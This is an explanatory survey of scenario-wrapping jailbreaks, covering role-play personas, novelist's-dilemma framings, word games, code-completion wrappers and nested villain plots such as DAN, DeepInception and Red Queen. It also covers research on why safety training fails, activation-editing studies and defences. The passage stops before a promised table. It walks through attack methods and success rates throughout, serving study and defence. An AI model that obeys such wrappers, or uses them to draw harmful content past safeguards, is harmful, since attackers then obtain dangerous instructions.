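# Jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as role-play, a word game, unfinished code or a fictional plan

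## What does it mean to wrap a harmful request in a scenario?

A scenario-wrapping jailbreak is a prompt that places a request a language model would normally refuse inside a task that looks innocent, such as helping a novelist with a chapter, solving a word puzzle, finishing a program or planning a villain's scheme for a story. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak more broadly as a prompt crafted to get past a system's safeguards and draw out answers it would normally refuse to give. People have traded scenario-wrapping prompts since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. When Maple and colleagues compared eleven attacks on eight models in 2026, those built on role-play and ready-made templates were among the most successful.

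### Safety training and refusal

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to continue an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up what that text contains, including harmful knowledge. Developers then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

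Each example in a typical safety dataset has three parts, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues explain in *WordGame* (2024): a harmful query, a preferred answer (usually a polite refusal) and a rejected answer that contains the harmful material. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one for similar queries. The model learns to refuse, but it keeps the knowledge behind the rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this training can fail when a query resembles nothing in the dataset, or when it calls for an answer that looks like neither the refusal nor the rejected text.

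### Payload and wrapper

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the formal picture. Let P be a harmful prompt that the model M refuses. The attacker applies a transformation T and submits T(P) instead. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then looks at the answer, and the jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true.

The judge compares the answer with the original request P and never sees the transformed version T(P), because the transformation can change the wording so much that the harmful aim no longer shows.

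Suppose, as a harmless example, that a bakery's chat assistant is instructed never to reveal the secret biscuit recipe. P is the plain question "What is the recipe?", which the assistant refuses to answer. Someone then makes the disguised request T(P), asking for a short story about the bakery in the hope that it will include the recipe. The assistant writes a good story without any measurements, which satisfies T(P) but doesn't answer P, so the jailbreak has failed. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) used a third label, "unclear", alongside refusal and compliance, for answers in which the model misunderstood the disguised prompt or went off topic, as the assistant would if it gave the recipe for a different biscuit.

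The prompt T(P) usually has two parts. The payload is the harmful request, and the wrapper, or scaffolding, is the text the attacker adds to disguise it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used this separation in a controlled experiment. They wrote four role-play wrappers, each made of a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply, and put the same wrappers around harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topics. They also switched the three components on and off in all eight combinations without changing the wording of the request. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does the reverse by having a language model rewrite a scenario to change its goal but keep its framing and tone.

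The same scenario can be used for many harmful requests, because the request inside it can be replaced. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak "universal" if it works on more than 75% of the harmful goals in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

The wrapper and the request cannot always be separated cleanly. Peláez-González and colleagues note that inserting a request into a fixed template can produce an ungrammatical sentence, which may confuse the model. Some methods also alter the request before wrapping it. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate operations, "prompt rewriting" and "scenario nesting". A plain role-play prompt leaves the original request in full view, while the prompts in that paper wrap a rewritten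 version.

### Four disguises for one recipe

The bakery's assistant might meet any of these:

- A role-play wrapper gives the model or the user a part to play: the user poses as a novelist who cannot finish a chapter until someone explains how the bakery makes its biscuits.
- A fictional-plan wrapper turns the forbidden content into a scheme belonging to a character: a rival baker in a story plots to copy the biscuit, and the model has to write out the plot in detail.
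- A word-game wrapper replaces the telling words with clues: the prompt never mentions a biscuit, and the model must work out the missing word from hints before answering a question with a blank in it.
- A code-completion wrapper presents the request as an unfinished program: the code contains an empty list, and the steps of the recipe are what the model must fill in.

Other papers classify these jailbreaks differently. *JailBound* (2026), for instance, puts role-play and fiction in one category, "scenario nesting", and requests translated into code or structured data in another.

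### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and researchers still sort attacks by them.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can set these objectives against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something improbable. Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to open its answer with a set phrase of cheerful agreement, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 complied with about seven of 32 harmful prompts under this instruction, two when the required opening was a bare "Hello!", and one without an attack. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the agreeable wording caused the extra compliance, rather than the mere presence of an extra instruction.

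Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read and act on an input unlike any safety example. The standard example is Base64, a way of encoding data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in Base64 and complied with about a third of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never complied, mostly because it could not understand the input. Making a model more capable can therefore create a new vulnerability. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the underlying problem to safety training, which uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

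Most accounts attribute role-play jailbreaks to competing objectives. Wei and colleagues classify the best-known role-play prompt this way, and *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does the same for role-playing attacks in general. The harmful request is often fully visible, but the instruction to stay in character conflicts with refusal. Peláez-González and colleagues also put nested stories, the basis of the main fictional-plan method, in this category. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced that method, explains it differently. It compares the model to the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter urged them on. This analogy with human psychology does not identify which part of the training fails.

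Word games and unfinished code are thought to exploit mismatched generalisation. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training makes models oversensitive to particular malicious words, so a query without them no longer resembles the training examples. Ren and colleagues argue similarly that safety training concentrates on ordinary language rather than code. Their attack became more effective, on average, as they encoded the request in forms less like ordinary language.

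The two failure modes are probably better treated as factors that can combine in one jailbreak than as separate categories. Ren and colleagues also suspect that training on code biases a model towards finishing a program whatever it contains, which resembles competing objectives. The word game, too, makes the model work through clues before it reaches the harmful part, and Zhang and colleagues expect the training for helpfulness to take over at that point. Both failure modes are still hypotheses, which Wei and colleagues could confirm only indirectly because the companies had not published the details of their models' training.

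The distinction still matters in practice because training a model against one kind of disguise can fail to protect it against another. Claude v1.3, a 2023 model that Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and even a harmless question in the same wrappers. Yet it complied with more than a third of the requests written in Base64.

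### Suffixes and long conversations

Wrappers differ from two other well-known kinds of attack. One appends a machine-made string to the harmful request. In the best-known version, GCG, a program starts from an arbitrary suffix, uses the model's gradients (which indicate how a change of token would affect the output) to find promising substitutions, keeps the string that makes an agreeable answer most probable, and repeats. The result is usually gibberish, and that makes it easy to catch by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

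perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)).

The test gives fluent prose a low score and gibberish a high one, so on its own it is much less useful for detecting a wrapper, which is ordinary prose or code that a person can read. Optimised prompts are also tied to the model used to find them, whereas anyone can send the same wrapper to any model. *BELLS-O* (2026) gives that tie to one model as a reason for leaving optimised prompts out of its tests of detection systems. The two categories overlap somewhat, since later optimisation methods also require the text to be readable.

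A scenario can disguise a harmful request in a single message, whereas multi-turn attacks spread the harmful aim over a conversation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes exchanges in which each message looks benign and the intent becomes explicit only late in the conversation. Attackers may still follow a scenario with requests for more detail, which is roughly why Xu and colleagues class DeepInception as a multi-round attack.

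### From "Do Anything Now" to automatic methods

The earliest famous wrapper was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a long hand-written prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character free of its maker's rules. Some versions gave the character a stock of points and took some away for each refusal. Ding and colleagues credit an online user called "walkerspider" with creating it in 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The earliest DAN prompt in that collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants had reached other forums and Discord channels about a month later. Most of the 803 accounts that posted the jailbreak prompts did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

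Publicity made these prompts less effective, as OpenAI kept updating its models. The basic DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023. About 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023.

By then, academic researchers were looking for methods that did not depend on one carefully written text. In November 2023 Li and colleagues published DeepInception, which asks for a story whose characters create further stories inside it. The same month Ding and colleagues released ReNeLLM, which automates the process. A language model rewrites the request using some of six operations, such as paraphrase or deliberate misspelling, then nests it in code, a table or a passage with a gap to fill. CodeAttack followed in March 2024, and WordGame, which uses GPT-3.5 to write its clues, in May. Timm and colleagues have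 since extended this modular approach to 67 techniques that combine into more than 100 million distinct prompts. They adapted published ideas but avoided exact copies because they expected that developers had already patched the familiar texts. In their tests of July 2026 they found many universal jailbreaks for two leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

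### Measuring and detecting attacks

Researchers usually score a method by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model is judged to have complied. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same judging method, number of attempts and standard of compliance. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4, Ding and colleagues obtained 71.6% when they judged answers with a list of keywords and 58.9% when another copy of GPT-4 read them. The GPT-4-judged rate rose to 96.0% when a request counted as a success if any of six differently worded prompts worked. Shen and colleagues require an actual answer to the question and count general remarks on the topic as a failure, while Wei and colleagues accept any answer on the topic and do not score its accuracy.

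Defenders can look for attacks with a guard model or a hidden-state probe. A guard model, such as Llama Guard, is a separate classifier that screens the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of the text. Both kinds of detector have a false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts they wrongly flag. This rate matters a great deal for wrappers because real novelists and programmers send very similar prompts.

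## How does role-play, or a novelist's dilemma, change what a model will say?

In a role-play jailbreak, the user may ask the model to play a character, such as asking a bakery's AI assistant to speak as the bakery's founder on baking day. The user may also pose as an author who needs a realistic passage. The request usually stays readable in both cases, but the disguise changes who is supposed to be speaking and the user's stated reason for wanting the text.

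Whether a model speaks as a character or writes as the scene's author may matter less than it seems. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) compared the two using harmless secrets, asking models for a character's dialogue in scenes that contained facts the character could not know. The models leaked those facts about as much in either role, possibly because published fiction often tells readers what its characters failed to notice, which makes writing from full knowledge the more familiar task. Most models could correctly state what the character could know, but still gave the secret away in the dialogue.

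The novelist's dilemma adds pressure to the author's form by claiming that the writer is in some kind of trouble and only the missing passage will help. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes such a template among the examples for a language model that writes attacks. According to the notes beside it, the template should work because the fiction puts distance between the request and reality, and because the writer's plight appeals to the target model's empathy. These notes are guidance for the attacking model, and no experiment in the paper tests them separately.

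### How the wrapper might work

If role-play works through competing objectives, as most accounts hold, the conflict develops in steps. First, the wrapper changes the model's task from answering a question to writing a good scene or staying in character. A refusal fails at the new task because it breaks character or leaves the scene unfinished. The stated purpose also gives the model a reason to comply, since helping a novelist is ordinarily good. Finally, once the model has begun answering in character, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, much as it did when Wei and colleagues made GPT-4 begin with a cheerful phrase.

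Ntais (2025), in *Jailbreak Mimicry*, calls the change of task "objective shifting" and the effect of the stated purpose "context legitimization". *Hiding in Plain Text* expresses a similar idea as a formula. A prompt has a goal G, which determines a task T, and a framing F. The model complies if

ω(F) · (r_T − b_T) > U.

Here r_T − b_T is a list of payoffs that depends only on the task, ω(F) is a list of weights that depends on the framing, and U is a threshold the model has learned. As an invented example, suppose that revealing the recipe scores +3 for helpfulness and −4 for confidentiality, and that the threshold is 0. If a plain question gives these weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is −1.9 and the assistant refuses. If the novelist's story reverses the weights, the total is +0.9 and the assistant complies, although the recipe is just as secret. The formula describes the behaviour but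 doesn't establish that a model computes anything like it.

Some evidence suggests that playing a character does not fully override a model's training. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters across the moral spectrum and found that they portray villains markedly worse than good people, especially when the part calls for deceit, manipulation or selfishness. It attributes this to a conflict with safety training. *RoleCDE* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which an assigned role's values conflicted with their trained values. The models systematically followed their trained values, even when given explicit instructions about the role, and the difficulty of the dilemma made little difference.

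A model can play a villain unconvincingly and still write out harmful instructions, so these results are consistent with the success of role-play jailbreaks. But the results make it doubtful that the attacks work mainly by giving the model a different set of values.

### Inventing a person

In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) assume that a model can produce many personalities and that safety training mostly shapes one of them, the truthful assistant. If so, a sufficiently detailed character should give answers that the assistant would refuse to give. They had the target model write a biography of an invented person with untrustworthy traits, gave it that biography in a new chat and questioned the character.

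They put 40 forbidden questions, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud, to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash under four conditions. Asked directly, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave dangerous information for one question and Gemini for none. When the models played "James Smith", a character with an ordinary name and no other details, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered five and Gemini 14. Each model answered 27 as "Marcus Blackwood", a more sinister name that a model had suggested. With a full biography, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 and Gemini all 40. The counts include answers that came with a warning or an ethical disclaimer, which were common when the model had only a name. All five of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as James Smith carried one, as did 12 of Gemini's 14. As Marcus Blackwood, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 10 of its 27 answers and Gemini in 19 of its 27. With a full biography, only one of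 GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and two of Gemini's had one.

The effect of the names is surprising, since a name doesn't describe what the character is willing to do. Collu and colleagues think that models associate certain names with certain kinds of people. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only four answers under the name "Dr. Cynthia Harrington", which a model had given to a propagandist, perhaps because "Dr." suggests someone trustworthy. Yet Gemini gave 28 under the same name. The names of notorious real people, such as Hitler, did not work at all.

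The benefit of the biography is harder to judge. Each character with only a name was asked all 40 questions, while each character with a biography was asked only the ten in its own specialism, such as malware for a hacker or fraud for a scammer. The higher rate could come from the biography, from matching the character to the topic, or from both.

An automated version used a second copy of the model to write the prompts. In 20 attempts per question, it succeeded at least once on 39 of the 40 questions with GPT-4o mini and on all 40 with GPT-4.1 mini. This is a much easier standard to meet than succeeding on the first try. The counts also leave out 113 of the 800 conversations with GPT-4o mini, in which the second copy refused to write the final question. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers, and its scores matched the researchers' on 97 of 100 randomly chosen answers.

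The models tended to drop the character when a request became too explicit, so the automated version rephrased each question as someone might ask it of that character. Hate speech was the most resistant category, possibly because it is hard to leave out the name of the targeted group. The harmful request in a role-play prompt is usually readable, but it may be less blunt than the original.

### Automating the author's excuse

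Ntais studied harmful requests framed as a novelist's dilemma, along with similar excuses. Ntais fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, to turn any harmful request into a narrative. The training data paired 529 harmful requests with narrative versions that had worked against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The test used 200 requests that the small model had not seen, with one attempt at each.

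The attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 81.0%, compared with 1.5% for the plain requests. Requests rewritten by a model without special training succeeded 12.0% of the time, and jailbreaks written by people succeeded 45.2% of the time. The same 200 prompts succeeded 79.5% of the time on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The 81.0% rate is probably inflated, because every training example had already succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B. The other three rates are better evidence that the method generalises. People judged whether each answer contained information someone could act on, and consulted Claude Sonnet 4 about the roughly 15% of cases they found doubtful. For Llama 3, the successes include answers that a filter removed after the model generated them, on the grounds that an attacker could read the text as it appeared.

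Success also depended on the subject. On GPT-OSS-20B, 67 of 72 requests about hacking succeeded, but only 15 of 27 about violence and physical harm did. Ntais suggests that models prioritize showing technical expertise. A simpler possibility is that technical requests are easier to excuse, since security teachers and game designers ask for realistic code.

The successful prompts followed three patterns: a screenwriter needs a believable scene, a game designer needs a working component, and a teacher needs material for a defensive exercise. Only the screenwriter's request depends on fiction in the ordinary sense. The teacher's request is presented as entirely real, so the model treating the text as "just a story" can't fully explain why the prompts worked. Ntais inferred the mechanisms from the answers and did not test them separately, for instance by keeping the role and removing the purpose.

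### What the parts of a wrapper contribute

Chowdhury and colleagues ran this kind of test. Their four wrappers resemble the teacher more than the novelist: an academic threat analyst, a colonel in military intelligence, a member of a "red team" that simulates attacks, and a historian of security breaches. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. Each had a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. If the harmful request were "List the steps of the secret biscuit recipe", the counterpart might be "List the steps of the bakery's published scone recipe".

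The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, which belong to three model families. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection of requests. When the requests were disguised with a wrapper, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers. For every model except Gemma, the plain prompts also included a standard system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, and this difference may explain some of the drop.

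The component experiment avoided that problem by treating the system message the same way throughout. These are its results for the eight combinations of persona, scenario and reply instructions, averaged for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over 457 requests and all four wrappers:

| Text added to the request | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
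| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Reply instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and reply instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and reply instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Used separately, the three parts raised harmful compliance by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points, a total of 21.6, but used together they raised it by 66.3. The persona had the smallest effect alone, and the scenario and reply instructions produced most of the combined increase without it. At least for these wrappers, a persona matters less than a situation and a detailed assignment. This fits *RoleCDE*'s finding that a role by itself rarely displaces a model's trained values.

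The table also shows that an attack can stop a model from refusing without getting a harmful answer. Two of the pairs had almost identical refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but their rates of harmful compliance differed by about 15 points. The remaining answers were harmless, off topic or too thin to be useful.

The labels are a weakness because, with Qwen3 included, the judging models marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, and no independent group of people checked a representative sample. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that if every doubtful label were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the reply instructions would still each increase harmful compliance when added to the other, but the persona's extra contribution could disappear.

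### The safety relay

The same researchers then examined the models' hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that a model produces for each token after each layer. The researchers averaged these states over the harmful requests and over the harmless counterparts, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting list, or vector, shows how the model's internal state differs between the two kinds of request.

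Call this difference r for plain prompts and δ for wrapped ones. The score

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

measures how much of the original difference survives the wrapper, where ⟨δ, r⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains in that direction. The researchers took the score at the tokens of the request itself, and again at the short marker that introduces the assistant's answer, which is the last thing the model reads before it starts to write.

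The models refused some AdvBench requests when they were plain but not when they were wrapped. For these requests, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When a model still refused the wrapped request, the score at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. These ranges cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. They exclude Qwen3 because it never refused a wrapped request, so the two outcomes could not be compared. The pattern was the same on HarmBench.

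Chowdhury and colleagues use "safety relay" to mean the link between these internal differences and the decision to refuse, and "safety-relay attenuation" to mean the weakening of that link. On their account, the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests while reading them, but the distinction is much weaker by the time the model begins to answer.

Part of this pattern is expected because these models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request cannot alter the hidden states at the request or the signal in them. The persona and some of the scenario come before the request, however, and could have changed that signal.

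To test whether the model's states at the start of the answer affect refusal, the researchers edited those states without changing the prompt. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal for up to 100% of the wrapped harmful requests that had got through. Removing the difference from plain harmful requests stopped the model from refusing up to 96.8% of them. These figures are the best results from a search over many settings, and the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had used to build them.

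In a stricter test, the researchers built the edits from one set of requests and measured their effect on another. For prompts without a persona, they shifted the states towards their average value without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell in all four models, by between 13.2 points in Qwen3 and 71.7 in Gemma. But the edit also increased refusals of the harmless counterparts, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so a defence that worked this way would turn away a large share of legitimate users.

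The most precise edit changed three of Llama's attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one token to another. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points and changed refusals of harmless requests by at most 0.4 points. However, the answers to harmless requests were poor to begin with. Only 14.3% were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Also, 230 of the 258 test requests had already appeared in earlier stages of the analysis.

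The edits are good evidence that the states at the start of the answer influence refusal. They do not prove that role-play succeeds by weakening the difference that the scores measure, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave that question open. They also found no clear function for the three heads, which responded to whether a prompt asked for an activity to be carried out or analysed, but also to different wordings of the same instruction.

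The pattern appeared in some further tests. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference; it still gave harmful help for 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was more resistant, but the red-team wrapper still raised its harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the signal again faded between the request and the answer. All of these are open-weight models, much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, whose internal states outsiders cannot examine.

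### Fooled or steered?

A wrapper could lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or it could make the model give less weight to harm it still recognizes.

The relay study supports the steering explanation, because the difference between harmful and harmless requests is mostly still present at the request. So does work by Qin and colleagues, cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which models complied with harmful role-play even though they acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning. Similarly, the models in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* correctly stated the boundary around harmless secrets and then crossed it.

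Steering may even lead a model to give harmful answers to harmless requests. When Llama received harmless requests with the red-team scenario and reply instructions, the judge labelled 31.4% of its answers harmful. The wrapper calls for a report on an attack, which may have made the answers harmful. Some of the labels may also be wrong, and the researchers could not tell the two explanations apart.

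But a model may recognise that the content is dangerous and still treat a colonel or a security teacher as entitled to it. The wrapper has then misled the model about the user's purpose, which Ntais calls context legitimization. The relay scores don't rule this out, because the harmful and harmless requests in each comparison came with the same false purpose. The scores are also averages over groups, so they don't show that a model recognised the harm in any single request. Most likely, role-play seldom hides what the user is asking for, and instead changes either how much the harm counts or whether the request seems justified.

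These possibilities call for different defences. If the model is fooled, it needs better training in recognising disguised requests, and Ntais recommends adding automatically generated narratives to the safety data. But such training may not carry over to new forms of disguise. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, the open-weight models that came closest to keeping secrets did so in one prompt format but not in another. For Gemma-4-31B, changing the layout of the scene information moved the result from 0 to 62 percentage points.

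If the model is steered, the warning is already inside it. A hidden-state probe could look for the warning at the request, where it is strongest, or further training could strengthen its connection to refusal. *Hiding in Plain Text* takes a related approach, separating the model's internal representation of a prompt's goal from that of its framing. Any such method has to avoid blocking honest novelists or causing the mass refusals that followed the edits to Gemma.

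Roles can also make a model's answers safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models roles such as a mother or a judge and used critics with similar roles to revise the answers. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, this reduced unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 from 81.4% to 3.6% without additional training. The critics may account for much of the reduction, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of roles alone.

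A simpler way to protect a secret like the biscuit recipe is to keep it out of the model's input, which was the most reliable fix in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. This works whether the model is fooled or steered. A bakery can leave the recipe out of its assistant's instructions, but a developer cannot do the same with dangerous knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining.

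## How does a villain's plan differ from role-play?

A fictional-plan jailbreak makes the harmful content part of a story's plot. In role-play, someone in the conversation plays a character, whereas in a fictional plan the assistant can narrate from outside the story. The characters own, want or discuss the harmful instructions. For example, two apprentices may work them out together, or a detective may have to learn them to foil a theft.

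Attackers often combine role-play with a villain's plan, for instance by posing as a novelist whose villain needs a realistic scheme. But each disguise gives the model a different reason to comply. A model playing a character would have to break character to refuse. When the model is narrating instead, it has no character to break, but the story needs the scheme, and the scheme is presented as the villain's.

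Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, explain this kind of disguise in terms of intent. On their account, a model infers the user's intent from the scenario and the task, and answers if that intent seems safe. A misleading scenario supplies a harmless explicit intent, I_e, that covers a harmful implicit one, I_i:

Safe(I_e) = 1, Safe(I_i) = 0.

The model answers because it acts on I_e and misses I_i. To check whether apparent intent affects refusal, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 100 harmful actions. It refused every question about how to carry out an action, but answered 96% of the questions about what the action was. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of question also call for different information, and a definition of burglary, for example, doesn't help anyone commit it.

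### Stories inside stories

DeepInception, a nested-story prompt that Li and colleagues published in 2023, is the founding example of the fictional plan. The attacker chooses the setting, often science fiction, and the number of story layers. The characters discuss how to reach the harmful goal, and the model reports what they decide. Li and colleagues set the characters against a villain to give the scheme a good cause and make the model less likely to refuse on moral grounds.

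The idea came from Milgram's obedience experiment of 1963. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for sessions at Yale University. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and sat at a panel of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. An experimenter told him to punish a "learner" for wrong answers with what seemed to be increasingly strong shocks. Li and colleagues cite the finding that 65% of the volunteers were willing to give potentially dangerous shocks.

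"DeepInception" compares the jailbreak to Milgram's obedience experiment, with the attacker as the experimenter, the model as the teacher and the story as the learner. It argues that the experimenter wore down the teacher's resistance with a series of explanations rather than direct commands, and that nested stories do the same to a model until it reaches a state of "self-loss". This reading of Milgram is debatable, because one of the experimenter's lines was "The experiment requires that you continue", which is closer to an order than an explanation.

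Li and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the argument. Let X be the harmful request, X′ the wrapper, H the harmful text and H′ the story around it. Then

p(H, H′ | X, X′) = p(H | H′, X, X′) · p(H′ | X, X′).

The last factor is the probability that the model writes the story H′, and the factor before it is the probability that the harmful text H follows that story. A safety-trained model is unlikely to produce H in reply to X alone, but it may readily write H′, and H may then be a natural continuation. To test this, Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of a set of harmful texts after different openings. Perplexity was lower, meaning the texts were more predictable, after a DeepInception story than after the output of a persuasive prompt or a plain request.

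The equation is a rule of probability that holds for any wrapper, and nothing in it refers to authority. It also fits a simpler explanation, which applies to role-play as well. A half-written story makes its next part probable, whether or not the model is obeying anyone.

### Depth, characters and setting

Li and colleagues then varied the parts of the prompt. Going from one layer to five made the answers more harmful, but with too many layers the answers sometimes strayed from the original goal. Adding characters made the attack more effective only some of the time, and five were enough. Science fiction worked reliably as a setting, while the effect of other settings depended on the model. On Llama-2, a setting combined with several layers worked better than either alone.

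These results suggest that nesting helps, but they do not explain why. Extra layers also make the story longer and leave more room for detail, so the gain may not come from the nesting itself. Li and colleagues attribute the result of a similar comparison to added complexity, which they say hides the attacker's aim and keeps the model's attention on the surface request. This explanation relies on concealment and does not depend on Milgram's experiments.

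### How DeepInception has aged

The original results are harmfulness scores, not attack success rates. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the paper reports the average grade as a percentage. The lowest possible score appears to be 20%, even for a model that refused every request. On requests from AdvBench, DeepInception scored 71.2% on Vicuna, 55.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.4% on GPT-4o, 42.8% on Llama-2 and 41.6% on GPT-4.

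A simple defence called self-reminder, which tells the model to answer responsibly, lowered DeepInception's scores on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-2 to between 20.0% and 21.6%. It had little effect on the score for Vicuna and none on the score for GPT-3.5. The scores also depended on which requests were tested. On another collection, Jailbench, DeepInception scored only 21.6% to 22.8% on five models, barely above the apparent minimum. An automated version, in which a second model asks follow-up questions, scored between 30.9% and 69.9%.

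*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code. Its version of DeepInception reached 42.0% on GPT-4, almost the same as the original 41.6%. However, the paper lists both figures as success rates, so the close match is hard to interpret. On GPT-5.1, the newest of the ten models tested, DeepInception never worked. Another attack in the same test succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% of the time, so the model's resistance to the old story prompt did not extend to jailbreaks in general.

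Other models remained vulnerable for longer. *HauntAttack* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepInception on 11 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The attack succeeded 1.0% of the time on o3-mini, 22.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.7% on DeepSeek-R1, and averaged 57.7% across all 11. Differences in safety training probably explain much of this variation. The attack's success rate on one small model fell from 91.6% to zero after additional safety training, although the training data included none of the attacks in the comparison.

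The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend as much on how answers are judged as on which model is tested. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepInception on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. A search for refusal phrases gave success rates of 48% to 78%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 0% for all three models, and a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was gave 30% to 50%. By the language model's grading, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with Vicuna, compared with 24% for the plain requests. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised DeepInception's rate to 66%.

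Later attacks have used the same general idea as the 2023 prompt. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) asked 26 leading models to analyse stories containing harmful content. They report an average success rate of 71.3%, though this figure may cover only their ten most effective prompts. In *A Mousetrap*, Yao, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined a villain's viewpoint with a long reasoning task and jailbroke several reasoning models.

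### Preventing someone else's plan

In Red Queen, the user claims to know someone who is planning something harmful, claims to be trying to stop it, and asks what the plan might look like. A user of the bakery's assistant might say that a colleague is about to leak the secret recipe, and ask what the leaked text would contain in order to recognise it. Unlike DeepInception, Red Queen presents its plot as fact.

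Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.1-70B to write the scenarios. In half of them the user has a relevant occupation, such as police officer, and in the other half a personal relationship with the supposed wrongdoer. Each scenario came as a single message and as conversations of three, four and five turns. The resulting 40 versions, combined with 1,400 harmful actions, produced 56,000 test cases. The researchers gave the target model each conversation in full and scored only its final answer, so it could not refuse earlier.

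They tested ten models. These are the attack success rates for three pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family:

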